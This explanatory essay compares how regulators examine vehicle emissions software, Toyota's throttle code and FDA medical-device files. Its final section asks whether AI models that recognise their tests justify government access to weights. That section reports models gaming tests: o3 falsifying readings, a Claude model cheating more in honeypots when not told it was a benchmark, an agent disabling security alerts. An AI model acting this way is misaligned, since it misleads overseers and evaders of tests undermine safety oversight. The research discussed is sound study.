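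In 2015, campaigners for repair and research asked for exemptions for vehicle software. The EPA opposed the exemptions in a July letter, two months before it accused Volkswagen. It argued that most people who altered engine software wanted more power or better fuel economy, and that their changes often raised emissions. The agency's enforcement staff later estimated that owners had removed or disabled emission controls on more than 550,000 diesel pickups in about a decade. But the locks the EPA wanted to keep also made it harder for outsiders to find a manufacturer's own defeat device.

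The Librarian granted two exemptions that October and delayed both for a year so that agencies could prepare. One lets people bypass locks to diagnose, repair or lawfully modify a vehicle. The other covers good-faith research into security flaws. The Librarian renewed both in 2018, 2021 and 2024, when it also added an exemption for owners who want the operating data their vehicles record. The current exemptions last until October 2027. They leave the Clean Air Act's ban on tampering in force, which addresses much of the EPA's concern. They do not clearly protect someone who reads firmware to find an emissions cheat, since that is neither a repair nor, in the usual sense, research into a security flaw. They also do not require manufacturers to help.

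An earlier exemption would probably not have exposed Volkswagen. Bosch's function sheet for the Passat, dated 2009, shows the whole acoustic condition in a diagram on page 3,102 of 8,771. Tuners eventually traded such documents, but no tuner is known to have raised the alarm before the West Virginia road tests. A reader who did not already suspect that the car could recognise a test had little reason to stop at a page about acoustics.

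### Toyota: two reviews of the source code

In the Toyota case, people suspected an unintentional fault after drivers complained that their cars accelerated without any command. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began a study in March 2010 at the request of Congress and asked NASA for engineers who understood electronics and software. NHTSA published the results in February 2011.

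Meanwhile, injured drivers and other owners were suing Toyota. Their lawyers hired Michael Barr, an expert in embedded software, who described his team's work in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013). The case that reached a verdict, *Bookout v. Toyota*, concerned a 2005 Camry that sped down an off-ramp in Oklahoma in 2007 and crashed, seriously injuring the 76-year-old driver and killing her passenger.

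| | NASA for NHTSA | Barr for the plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of access | Toyota provided its code for a federal safety study | A secure room in Maryland, as part of the lawsuits |
| People and time | 30 engineers, ten months, covering electronics as well as software | Seven engineers from January 2012 |
| Code | More than 280,000 lines | Hundreds of thousands of lines |
| Conclusion | No electronic fault found that would explain the high-speed cases | Defects that could cause unintended acceleration, and probably did in this crash |

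The figures for NASA come from Tech Briefs' *CodeSonar, Coverity Prevent, and Uno software*. NASA's team ran three static-analysis tools on Toyota's code. It also used simulation and model checking, a method that explores every state a simplified version of a program can reach. A blog summary, *NHTSA-NASA Study of Unintended Acceleration in Toyota Vehicles* (2011), quotes the team's warning that no single technique "can reliably intercept all vulnerabilities". NASA also cautioned that the electronics could still be at fault, even though it had found no proof that they were. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood was much firmer when he announced the result, saying there was no electronic cause.

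Barr told the court that he had spent about 2,000 hours on the code over 15 months and written an 800-page report, according to the trade article *Embedded Expert* (2013). He theorized that a memory fault could stop one of the tasks the engine computer runs side by side. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a firm that investigates vehicle defects, he testified that this task controlled the throttle, cruise control and much else. If it stopped while the throttle was open, the throttle could stay open. The court papers call it Task X because the parties kept its real name secret even at the trial.

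Philip Koopman, the plaintiffs' other software expert, criticised Toyota's program for having more than 10,000 global variables, which are values that any part of a program can change, so a mistake in one part can affect another. "Five, ten, okay, fine. 10,000, no, we're done," he testified. Toyota had also not checked the source code of a second processor, which came from its supplier Denso.

Dunn (2013) reported in *Toyota's killer firmware* that the jury found against Toyota on 24 October 2013. The jury awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before jurors could consider punitive damages.

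The two reviews differed partly because they answered different questions. NASA was looking for a fault that would explain a large number of reported incidents. Barr had to persuade a jury that a fault was more likely than not to have caused one crash, and he was working for the side making that claim. He also had more time and could start from NASA's work. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* records that engineers could not monitor responses inside the engine computer while running their test scenarios, and that this work did not cover faults in timing margins.

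NASA also relied on what Toyota told it. Barr testified that NASA wrongly believed the 2005 Camry's main processor had memory that corrected its own errors. This matters because his theory began with an error in that memory. The source code doesn't show what kind of memory the chip contains, so the reviewers needed accurate hardware documents or the hardware itself.

PVS-Studio's *Toyota*, a blog post by a maker of code-checking tools, reports that NASA found 7,134 violations of MISRA, a set of rules for writing car software in the C language, while Barr found 81,514. NASA's tools could check only 35 of the rules, so the gap probably comes more from the method than from how careful each team was. Neither count measures how many of the violations could make a car accelerate.

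Neither review established what happened in the Oklahoma crash. The Camry had no recorder to show which pedal the driver pressed, and Toyota argued that she had pressed the wrong one. Koopman (2014) cites 150 feet of skid marks as a sign that the throttle was open while she was braking. The skid marks did at least as much as the code to connect Barr's theory with the accident. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) argued that his conclusion about Task X did not stand up to technical scrutiny. Car makers had hired its author's company by the time it appeared, but the plaintiffs had hired Barr, and neither fact settles the technical question. Barr's review showed that the software was badly built and could fail dangerously, but it is much less certain that the software failed that day.

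### What courts make of the code

Domke has since analysed dozens of engine controllers, according to the Chaos Computer Club's *10 years of Dieselgate* (2025), the announcement of a talk he gave with Karsten Burger in December 2025. Burger, a physicist and software developer, has been a court-appointed expert on diesel emissions since 2021 and uses reverse engineering in that work. More often than not, courts found that the suspicious logic Domke had identified was a defeat device. This is his own account, and he presumably looked hardest at cars that had already done badly on the road. The announcement also emphasises a problem that his early talks hardly touched, which is how to document software in an expert report when its makers never intended the public to understand it.

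An English judgment shows that a party can use expert evidence to prove much of what the software does and still lose. About 1.6 million owners had sued a long list of car makers. In *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (Cockerill, 2026), the judge recorded that the claimants alleged about 40 devices, only about seven of which allegedly recognised the test. The parties examined the original and updated software, restored sample cars to their earlier software, and tested them in the laboratory and on the road. The experts' reports ran to more than 10,000 pages.

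The judge rejected most of the main allegations. Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026) quotes her ruling that the law covers only devices with an "intentional and/or impermissible purpose" of making the emission controls work differently when they sense the test. She upheld allegations about a coolant-temperature device in some Mercedes cars and a combustion mode in some Peugeots and Citroëns. The claimants' lawyers said her reading of the law was much narrower than that of courts elsewhere in Europe. Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026) expects appeals, and notes that she also said what she would have decided under a broader test.

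Under the broad test, experts can prove most of a case from the software and some measurements, because they only have to show that a device weakens the emission controls in normal driving. Under the judge's test, they also have to show its purpose. Volkswagen's curves come close to proving purpose by themselves, since there is no good reason for an engine to compare its journey with a government test schedule. A temperature limit rarely comes close, and evidence of its purpose is more likely to be in an email or in a label like Fiat's "homologation".

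### What a reader needs first

Measurements came before the code in every one of the emissions cases. Domke used them to choose which cars to open, and in the Opel case, results differed by a factor of six between tests at 10 degrees and at the usual temperature, which suggested what to look for. Investigators then had to record the software's variables on a moving car, because a condition in the firmware matters only if real driving meets it. Opel's controller made this easier by storing a code for its reason whenever it reduced exhaust-gas recirculation. The value for "load limit" appeared during most of Domke's road driving but never in the official test. The CFTC had reached a similar view of trading programs when it added log files to its proposal.

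Domke concluded that his method could not be scaled up to all the cars that needed checking. He wanted experts to have access to the source code, as Microsoft allows for Windows, along with comments and an explanation of why engineers chose each curve. He also wanted drivers to be able to record what their cars' software was doing. Source code would have spared him breaking the lock and reconstructing the names. He would still have had to find the few lines that mattered and the settings for the particular model, and Opel boasted of having thousands of settings.

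Domke read code most efficiently when he already knew where to look. In July 2016 Germany's vehicle regulator, the KBA, asked him to review Opel's new software for the Zafira. He rechecked the places he had criticised and found that Opel had dealt with each of them. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, an environmental group, then measured the same car on the road with the old software and the new. Its NOx emissions fell from among the worst in the German tests to slightly above the limit.

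## What the FDA reads when it reviews device software

FDA reviewers decide whether a device's software is safe enough to sell by reading the maker's account of what the software must do, what could go wrong, how engineers designed it and how it performed in tests, usually without reading any of the code. This account is part of the premarket submission, the maker's application for permission to sell the device.

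For most moderate-risk devices, the maker submits a 510(k), named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, meaning that it has the same intended use and that any new technology leaves it as safe and effective as the old one. The riskiest devices go through premarket approval, in which the maker must prove safety and effectiveness directly, usually with clinical trials.

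### Basic and Enhanced documentation

FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (June 2023) describes what the agency wants to know about software. This guidance isn't binding, so a maker may support its submission some other way, but it then has to persuade reviewers who expected the usual documents.

The amount of documentation depends on the harm a software failure could cause. A device needs Enhanced documentation if a fault in any software function could create a probable risk of death or serious injury to the patient, the user or anyone nearby. Every other device with software needs Basic documentation. The maker proposes the level and must judge the risk as if there were no safeguards. A pump that could deliver a fatal dose therefore needs Enhanced documentation even if an alarm would almost certainly stop it in time. The maker must also consider foreseeable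 misuse and weak cybersecurity.

The FDA gives 27 worked examples of the documentation level a device needs. A forehead thermometer needs Basic documentation and a hospital ventilator needs Enhanced. The agency generally expects Enhanced documentation for Class III devices, its highest-risk class, but a Class III pressure sensor that doctors implant in the artery to the lungs needs only Basic. This is because the danger comes from the implant and the procedure, and the software runs on a reader outside the body.

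| Document | Basic | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Software description, risk file, requirements, architecture diagram, version history, list of unresolved faults | Sent | Sent |
| Design specification | Maker keeps it | Sent |
| Development and maintenance practices | Summary | Summary and the full configuration and maintenance plans |
| Tests | Summary of all testing, with full procedures and results for the whole system | The same, with full procedures and results for each unit of code and for the units working together |

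A maker can instead declare that its development and maintenance practices follow the relevant parts of IEC 62304, an international standard for medical software.

Source code is not on the list. The guidance mentions code only when describing checks the maker's own engineers might do, such as inspecting it line by line or tracing it back to the design. At an FDA webinar the next month, transcribed as FDA's *Final Guidance* (2023), a participant asked what the agency meant by tracing test cases to source code. Justin Post, an FDA policy analyst, replied that reviewers look at documentation and said, "We're not looking at source code." He added that if they find problems in the documents, they can ask for more information. The FDA has chosen not to ask for code routinely, but the guidance does not rule out requesting it.

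Since the 2023 revision, FDA reviewers have routinely received slightly less information about how a device's software is designed. *Content of Premarket Submissions for Software Contained in Medical Devices* (2005) sorted devices into three "levels of concern", and makers sent the design specification for the top two. The FDA now expects most devices from the middle level to need only Basic documentation, which doesn't routinely include that specification, the document that comes closest to describing the code. The agency said it was asking for the minimum it generally needs. This saves makers and reviewers work, but it also makes a weak design easier to miss.

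### An infusion pump's file

An infusion pump delivers fluids, such as painkillers or nutrients, into a patient at a set rate. The FDA lists a hospital infusion pump among its Enhanced examples because a wrong flow rate or a failure to deliver could kill. Suppose a company's engineers worry that on their new pump a nurse will type 10 millilitres an hour, the keypad will register the zero twice, and the pump will deliver 100. FDA's *White Paper* (2010) describes a pump that did this because of a software problem called "key bounce". The company's file would address the fault as follows.

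1. In the risk file, the maker records the hazard, rates the possible harm as death, and lists its safeguards. The FDA prefers a safer design to automatic limits and alarms, and prefers both to warnings and training. Here the software might ignore a second signal that arrives too soon after the first, and also refuse any rate above a maximum for the drug.
2. In the requirements, the maker states what the software must do: one press enters one digit.
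3. The architecture diagram shows how the keypad's signal reaches the part of the software that sets the rate, and then the motor.
4. The design specification describes how the software meets the requirement, for example by waiting until the key has been open for 50 milliseconds before accepting another press.
5. The test reports cover the keypad code alone, then the keypad and motor code together, then the finished pump. Each gives the expected result, the actual result and a pass or fail.
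6. The version history shows which version each test used. If the maker tested version 2.1 and intends to sell version 2.3, it must explain what changed and whether the change affects safety.
7. The list of unresolved faults covers bugs that the maker knows about and has decided to leave. If the screen takes a second too long to redraw, the maker describes how it found the problem and why it is acceptable.

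Reviewers can trace a hazard from the risk file to the test that shows the safeguard working, and they can ask why any safeguard lacks a test.

The FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) also recommended that pump makers organise their evidence as a "safety assurance case", which links each claim about the pump to evidence through an explicit argument. The maker might claim that a repeated keystroke cannot cause an overdose, present test results, and argue that the tests covered worn keypads as well as new ones. Reviewers compare the argument with reports of failures from pumps already in use. The FDA tried the method on 30 submissions between 2010 and 2012. It found that makers took longer to answer its questions but withdrew fewer submissions and won more clearances, while its own review time hardly changed.

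The file can be honest and consistent and still be wrong about the code. Suppose a programmer switched off the keypad check while the pump was running on its battery, to make bench work easier, and forgot to restore it. The design specification says nothing about batteries, and the testers ran the pump only while it was plugged in. The documents would all agree, but the pump would still turn 10 into 100 whenever a nurse reprogrammed it during a patient's transfer between wards. Someone reading the keypad code would have a fair chance of noticing the exception.

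### When the FDA did analyse code

The FDA explains on its page about infusion-pump research that checking how a company develops its software gives "only indirect insight" into the software's quality, and that only the simplest systems can be tested comprehensively. A modern pump may contain more than 100,000 lines of code. From about 2007, the agency's software researchers published work on static analysis, which uses tools to trace the paths a program could take.

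Static analysis is good at finding certain hidden errors, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than it has reserved and may overwrite whatever comes next. If a pump stored a drug's name just before the infusion rate, a very long name could corrupt the rate. Testers would probably never try a name that long, but a static analysis tool can detect that the program would accept one. The same tool would be much less likely to flag the forgotten battery exception, which is a dangerous but valid instruction.

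The FDA used these tools mainly after something had gone wrong. *CDRH Software Forensics Lab*, a report in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet, describes a laboratory in the FDA's device centre that looked for the causes of the most troubling software failures in devices on the market. The agency hoped that manufacturers would in future pay for such analysis before selling their devices.

Few results have become public. The most detailed are in *Static Analysis Helps FDA Investigate Infusion Pump Defects*, a 2011 Medical Design Briefs article by Paul Anderson of GrammaTech. The company sells CodeSonar, one of the tools that NASA ran on Toyota's code. FDA investigators used CodeSonar on the 200,000 lines of code in a widely used device that had failed in the field. Complaints had already led the manufacturer to 118 bugs. The tool found 82 of them and another 45 errors that nobody had reported.

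Anderson had a product to sell, and he named neither the device nor its maker. He also did not say how many of the 45 new errors could have hurt a patient, or whether the tool found the bug that caused the failure. His account is still useful evidence, because the device had presumably reached the market with acceptable paperwork even though its code contained well over a hundred errors. The tool also missed 36 known bugs, so a clean result from it would not have shown that the device was safe.

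### The 2010 offer to pump makers

Infusion pumps were the obvious place to try this before sale. From 2005 through 2009 the FDA received about 56,000 adverse event reports about them, and makers carried out 87 recalls. The agency put 14 of these recalls in Class I, for devices reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, and 70 in the less serious Class II. The reports included more than 500 deaths, according to an FDA press release. The pump did not necessarily cause the harm in each case, since nurses also make mistakes and patients on pumps are often very ill. But the agency concluded that many of the problems came from poor design and engineering, across manufacturers and types of pump. Software defects, including alarms that failed to sound, were among the most common problems.

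In April 2010 the FDA announced that dealing with infusion pump failures case by case had not worked, and started the Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative. In a letter dated 23 April, it told manufacturers they could send in their code before submitting a new or modified pump for review, and its experts would run static analysis on the code to help find errors early.

Manufacturers could choose whether to submit their software for static testing at the FDA's facilities, as the agency's later account, *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, states. The trade magazine MD+DI, however, described the testing as part of the new requirements that manufacturers would have to meet.

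That account does not name any company that accepted or report any error that the FDA found this way. It gives figures for other parts of the initiative, including the 30 submissions in the safety-case trial and the 20 manufacturers that the agency inspected. The response was probably small, because the FDA would have had good reason to mention it if many companies had sent their code. Confidentiality could explain why the agency named no companies, but it would not have prevented the agency from publishing a total.

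Companies had little reason to accept. A maker that sent in its code would give the agency a list of its bugs shortly before asking it for clearance. It could instead buy the same kind of tool and fix the errors privately, and the FDA noted that device makers were increasingly doing so. That may protect the public nearly as well, provided the companies with the worst software also buy the tools, but a voluntary offer can't make those that don't submit their code.

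### Clearance, inspection and records

The FDA can leave code with the maker because it has strong powers over everything else. The first is its power to refuse clearance. If the documents don't satisfy a reviewer, the agency can pause the review until the company answers, and the company cannot sell the device if it doesn't. As with the EPA's certificates, the maker must resolve any doubts.

The FDA's second power is inspection. Section 704 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets its staff enter a device factory at reasonable times, after showing credentials and a written notice, and copy the records the law requires the maker to keep. They don't need a subpoena or any suspicion of wrongdoing. Refusing an inspection is an offence, and if a company blocks one, the FDA can treat its device as adulterated, which makes it illegal to sell.

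The Act protects some kinds of information from inspectors, such as sales and pricing data, but it doesn't mention source code. Device makers must keep the results of their design work, and code is the main result of designing software, so an inspector has a strong argument for seeing it. This is close to the standing access that the CFTC proposed in 2015, but it has caused much less protest. Device companies are used to inspections, inspectors seldom need the code, and the FDA must keep trade secrets confidential.

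The FDA warned in 2010 that it might in some cases withhold clearance of an infusion pump until it had inspected the factory. By law, it may refuse 510(k) clearance over poor manufacturing practices only where they are substantially likely to present a serious risk to health. Starting in November 2011, it inspected all 20 companies then registered as making infusion pumps. It kept those with serious findings under surveillance or inspected them again until they had corrected the problems, and planned to visit the others every two years. The FDA reported that later findings improved but gave no numbers.

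The quality-system rule, which governs how companies design and make devices, determines what inspectors can check. A new version took effect on 2 February 2026 and adopts the international standard ISO 13485. One small change may be the most useful for software. Inspectors can now read the internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews that the old rule let companies withhold. If the pump maker's own auditor had complained that nobody tested the keypad on battery power, an FDA inspector could now read the complaint.

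Congress has also made one software document compulsory, the software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components in a device. The requirement comes from Section 524B, which has applied to new submissions since 29 March 2023 and covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The maker must also have a plan for dealing with security flaws and supply updates after sale. When researchers discover a flaw in a common networking component, the list shows whether a particular pump contains that component. It reveals almost nothing about code that the maker wrote itself.

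### AI-enabled devices

By January 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, many of them for reading medical images. In its 2023 guidance, the FDA already asks their makers which methods and models they used, where, when and how they collected the data behind them, and what they did about bias. The guidance lists AI software that examines retinal images for disease as an example that needs Enhanced documentation, because a false result could lead to serious injury.

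In January 2025 the agency published much more detailed draft guidance for AI-enabled devices. It asks makers to explain each model, including its inputs, outputs and architecture, and how they trained and tuned it. Makers should show that they kept test data separate from training data, and report performance by patient group, such as sex or age. They should also explain how they will watch for declining performance after sale. The draft includes attempts to copy the model among the security threats that makers should consider.

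The FDA asks makers to explain their models, which they can do without submitting the weights. The agency treats weights much as it treats source code. The company keeps them, and reviewers read about them and about how the model performed.

This approach is reasonable for a narrow device. A company can collect several thousand retinal photographs, have specialists diagnose each one, and count how often the software agrees. Reading the weights would add little to that count. But the test's value depends on the photographs, which the company usually chooses. If they all came from one brand of camera, the result might not hold in a clinic that uses another.

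The approach works less well for software that changes after sale or that people can use in an unlimited number of ways. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to clear a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The maker of the retinal software could describe in advance how it would retrain the model on images from new cameras and which tests the new version would have to pass, then release that version without another submission. The weights in use would differ from those that produced the results the reviewers read, and the FDA would rely on the company to follow the plan. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use. That November its advisers discussed mental-health devices that use generative AI. Patients can type anything into such devices, so test conversations can cover only a tiny part of what might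 happen.

### Where the paperwork fails

The documents the FDA reviews are good evidence of whether a company worked carefully. A company that never considered repeated keystrokes will find it hard to produce a risk assessment, a requirement, a design and three levels of tests for them. It could write these afterwards, but the FDA warns that records made long after the work may raise doubts about whether the company controlled its design.

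The documents a company submits are much weaker evidence when the company lies, as the EPA learned from Volkswagen's incomplete list of emission controls. In February 2024 the FDA warned device makers that some outside laboratories were supplying fabricated test data, or data copied from other companies' submissions. The agency can catch copying relatively easily because it holds both files, but concealment is harder to detect. In 2024 Magellan Diagnostics agreed to plead guilty and pay $42 million for hiding from the FDA a malfunction that made its blood tests for lead read too low. The malfunction was not a software fault, but a company could hide a software fault in the same way.

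Most device companies have better reasons to be honest than Volkswagen did. Volkswagen's software saved the company money and harmed people who would never know, whereas a pump that delivers ten times the intended dose harms the hospital's own patients and exposes the maker to lawsuits. The FDA's approach therefore suits accidental faults better than deliberate ones, and most known problems with pumps have been accidental.

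Accidental faults still get through review. The pump with key bounce reached hospitals, as did the pumps behind the 87 recalls. In 2011 the computer scientist Kevin Fu, who later led the FDA's work on device cybersecurity, told reporters that regulators had been "caught off guard as to how significant software would be", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Medical device software criticized as under-regulated* (2011).

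Software faults in infusion pumps continued after the 2010 initiative. Smiths Medical recalled more than 85,000 pumps because of them (Fierce Biotech, *Software issues lead Smiths Medical to recall over 85,000 infusion pumps*). The FDA classified both the recall of the company's Model 3500 and the recall of about 60,000 of its Model 4000 pumps as Class I. The agency knew of one injury and no deaths from the Model 3500's software, and updates corrected the faults in both models.

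The FDA deals with such faults mainly after sale. A manufacturer must normally report within 30 days of learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. It must then investigate the cause. Most recalls are formally voluntary, and the remedy for software is often an update. But the agency can also order a recall. In 2010 it rejected a proposal from the manufacturer Baxter for dealing with its troubled Colleague pumps, and ordered the company to recall and destroy them.

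Reporting has the same weakness as the premarket file, because it starts with the manufacturer's own diagnosis. In its 2014 guidance, the FDA noted that some pump makers had reported the cause of a problem as "unknown", and that later analysis traced many of these problems to design faults. An outsider with access to the code might have helped most in those cases, and the FDA had by then built a laboratory for that work.

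Manufacturers also first decide for themselves whether a software change is big enough to need a new clearance. In early 2020, Becton Dickinson (BD) recalled its Alaris pumps, which are common in American hospitals, over software errors that BD had linked to 55 injuries and one death. It largely stopped selling the pumps until the FDA cleared an updated version in July 2023. BD's submission for that version also had to cover changes it had made since its earlier clearances. In December 2024, BD agreed to pay $175 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the risks to the pump's regulatory status.

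## Does a model that recognises its tests justify access to its weights?

Volkswagen's engine software recognised the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only while the test lasted. Frontier AI models can often tell when somebody is testing them, so a government that relies on tests could be misled in a similar way. This is the most direct argument from the Volkswagen case to a demand for model weights, and it has five steps:

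1. A product that can recognise a test can pass it and behave differently in use.
2. Frontier models can recognise tests.
3. Black-box tests are therefore not enough.
4. Access to the weights would reveal the difference between behaviour under test and behaviour in use.
5. Governments should therefore be able to demand the weights.

Step 1 is true, but it describes only a possibility. To mislead a regulator, a product has to recognise the test and, because of that, change its behaviour in a way that improves the result. Volkswagen's engineers designed their cars to do all of this. Researchers have much better evidence that AI models recognise tests than that they behave better as a result.

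### How often models recognise a test

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the easiest way to measure evaluation awareness is to search that text for remarks like "This looks like a test of alignment", which came from OpenAI's model o3. Apollo Research and OpenAI published an early measurement of o3 in September 2025, and OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) gives more detail. The researchers repeatedly gave o3 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend, during part of its training in skills such as coding, before it had any safety training. The share of these tests in which o3's reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent, even though this part of the training included no alignment exercises. On tests of skill, the share stayed at zero.

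The reasoning is an unreliable guide, however, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two versions of Anthropic's Claude by the UK's AI Security Institute. When the institute asked the models after each interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of the tests and the newer Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. Yet the share of interactions in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. Anyone who had read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was easier to test.

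OpenAI had the same problem with o3. In one test, the model has to log readings that exceed a permitted limit, and the researchers check whether it falsifies them. Between the end of skills training and release, the share of runs in which o3 reasoned about graders or monitoring fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. Falsification and similar misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. These drops could mean that safety training worked, or that o3 learned not to write such thoughts down, and OpenAI said it could not yet tell which.

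Researchers can also show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each model, the researchers chose up to five questions that best brought out its ability to tell the two kinds apart, such as whether anyone would act on the answer or merely score it. They measured how often a model would rank a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three companies' closed model families, the newest model scored highest.

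These scores probably overstate what models notice unprompted. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that asking a model whether it is being tested suggests that it is. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by scoring only how models ranked the transcripts, since a question that makes every transcript look more like a test leaves the ranking unchanged. They also assumed that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. They found that transcripts written by Claude looked more like real use to every model, so the source of the "real" examples can change which model appears most aware.

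Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reported that Neo Research had also found the ability to recognise tests in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The four openly available models in Li and colleagues' study scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and a regulator can study the weights of such models without having to demand access.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits of its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the result from the system card,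 the safety document that Anthropic publishes with a model. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, the examiners judged that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

### Whether recognition improves the result

The 43 percent figure does not show whether Mythos 5.2 behaved better or worse in those audits, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The direction is crucial to the comparison with Volkswagen, because Volkswagen's cars deceived regulators by polluting less in the laboratory than on the road.

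Some models behave better when they have reason to think they are being monitored. Researchers in India gave ten models everyday dilemmas in which following a rule meant setting aside a value such as sympathy. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, reports that the models followed the rule more often when the prompt suggested monitoring than when it ruled monitoring out, by an average of about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. But because the prompts gave the models this information, the experiment doesn't show whether they would have worked it out themselves.

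The result that most resembles Volkswagen comes from a forum post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs in a "honeypot", a test scenario that offers the model an easy way to cheat. When peralice added a line at the start stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of behaviour, it cheated in 7 percent. With the same line, the previous version, Fable 5.1, went only from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little in most of the group's other honeypots, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark that nobody had built as a trap. A regulator who used only honeypots would therefore have judged the model too favourably. The author did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and reports the effect of the added line in only one scenario.

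OpenAI found the opposite in its own models. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published in November. They compared six models' behaviour in a safety test about respecting warnings with their behaviour in similar real situations, taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of the test cases and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real ones. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

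This seems to be because the models often guessed wrongly what the test was for. When a model worked out that it was supposed to respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. When it assumed the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, it succeeded only 22.8 percent of the time, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen say they could match test cases with real ones only approximately.

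Other experiments have found little effect. Donnelly and colleagues cite one in which adding or deleting remarks about testing in the reasoning of openly available models changed their answers only slightly, if at all. So the evidence supports a weaker claim than step 1, that recognising a test can shift a model's results in either direction, by an amount that varies across models and tests. That is still a serious problem for a regulator, who can't correct for an error of unknown size and direction.

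### The counterpart of a road test

The Volkswagen case is evidence against step 3's assumption that a regulator who can't trust the usual tests has to look inside the product. The road tests that exposed the cars were also black-box tests, and they worked because the cars were driving normally. CARB's later laboratory test, which repeated the middle phase of the schedule, worked because the software was not programmed for it. The usual tests failed because they were predictable, and a model's tests can be made less predictable.

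OpenAI's researchers have tried to build something close to a road test for AI models. They take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove its reply, and have the new model write its own. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models suspected a test about as often in these replays as in real use, and much more often in traditional tests. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the replays predicted the new model's rate after release better than the previous model's record did in 8 of 11 cases. They also predicted better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts in all 4 cases where the researchers could compare the two.

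Replays work less well for models that use tools, such as a programming assistant that opens files and runs commands. The researchers have to simulate the computer's responses, and Infobae reports that OpenAI warns a model may notice inconsistencies in them. OpenAI also says that scenarios that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Cars are easier to test realistically because they can be driven on real roads.

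The other counterpart is monitoring in actual use, which requires no simulation. A user once told an OpenAI agent not to send messages on the chat service Slack, and the agent switched off security alerts because it applied the instruction to them too. A test designer would probably not have thought of that case. In an account of safety for models that work on long tasks, OpenAI says it paused internal use of a new model after incidents and turned the failures into new tests. It says that improving the model's results on those tests made it safer in use.

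An outsider can do part of this without special access. Just as the West Virginia team rented a Jetta, anyone can pay for an account and give a model ordinary-looking work. But such a car emits too much NOx on practically every hilly drive, whereas a model may misbehave only rarely. If a model did something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, a tester who held 1,000 conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. A company with records of a million conversations would have about a hundred examples. The outsider also cannot test a model that the company uses only internally.

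The developer therefore holds the best evidence about behaviour in use. PulseAugur's *OpenAI unveils deployment simulation to predict AI model behavior* reproduces OpenAI's statement that its replays work best with representative data from real use, which outside evaluators often can't get. Replays using a public collection of conversations were less precise but still useful. A regulator who wanted the equivalent of a road test would learn more from the developer's records of use, with users' identities removed, than from the weights. Unlike measurements of a car's exhaust, these records raise privacy problems.

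Step 3 is thus true of the familiar tests but not of black-box testing in general. It becomes more convincing as models get better at spotting artificial scenarios. It is also more convincing for dangers that regulators can't wait to discover by monitoring models in use, such as a model helping someone build a weapon.

### What access to the internals adds

A tester who can only send prompts sees what the model writes, but one who has the weights, or full control of a computer that runs them, can also retrain the model, read its internal activity, and change that activity while the model runs.

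Retraining, or fine-tuning, means continuing the training on examples the tester chooses. Suppose a model does badly on a chemistry test because it has recognised the test and is holding back. Fine-tuning it on a few hundred correct answers might bring the knowledge out. That would be useful evidence about what a thief or a careless customer could make the model do, but poor evidence about how the model behaves in ordinary use, because the tester has changed it. Li and colleagues avoided fine-tuning so as not to overestimate what models recognise.

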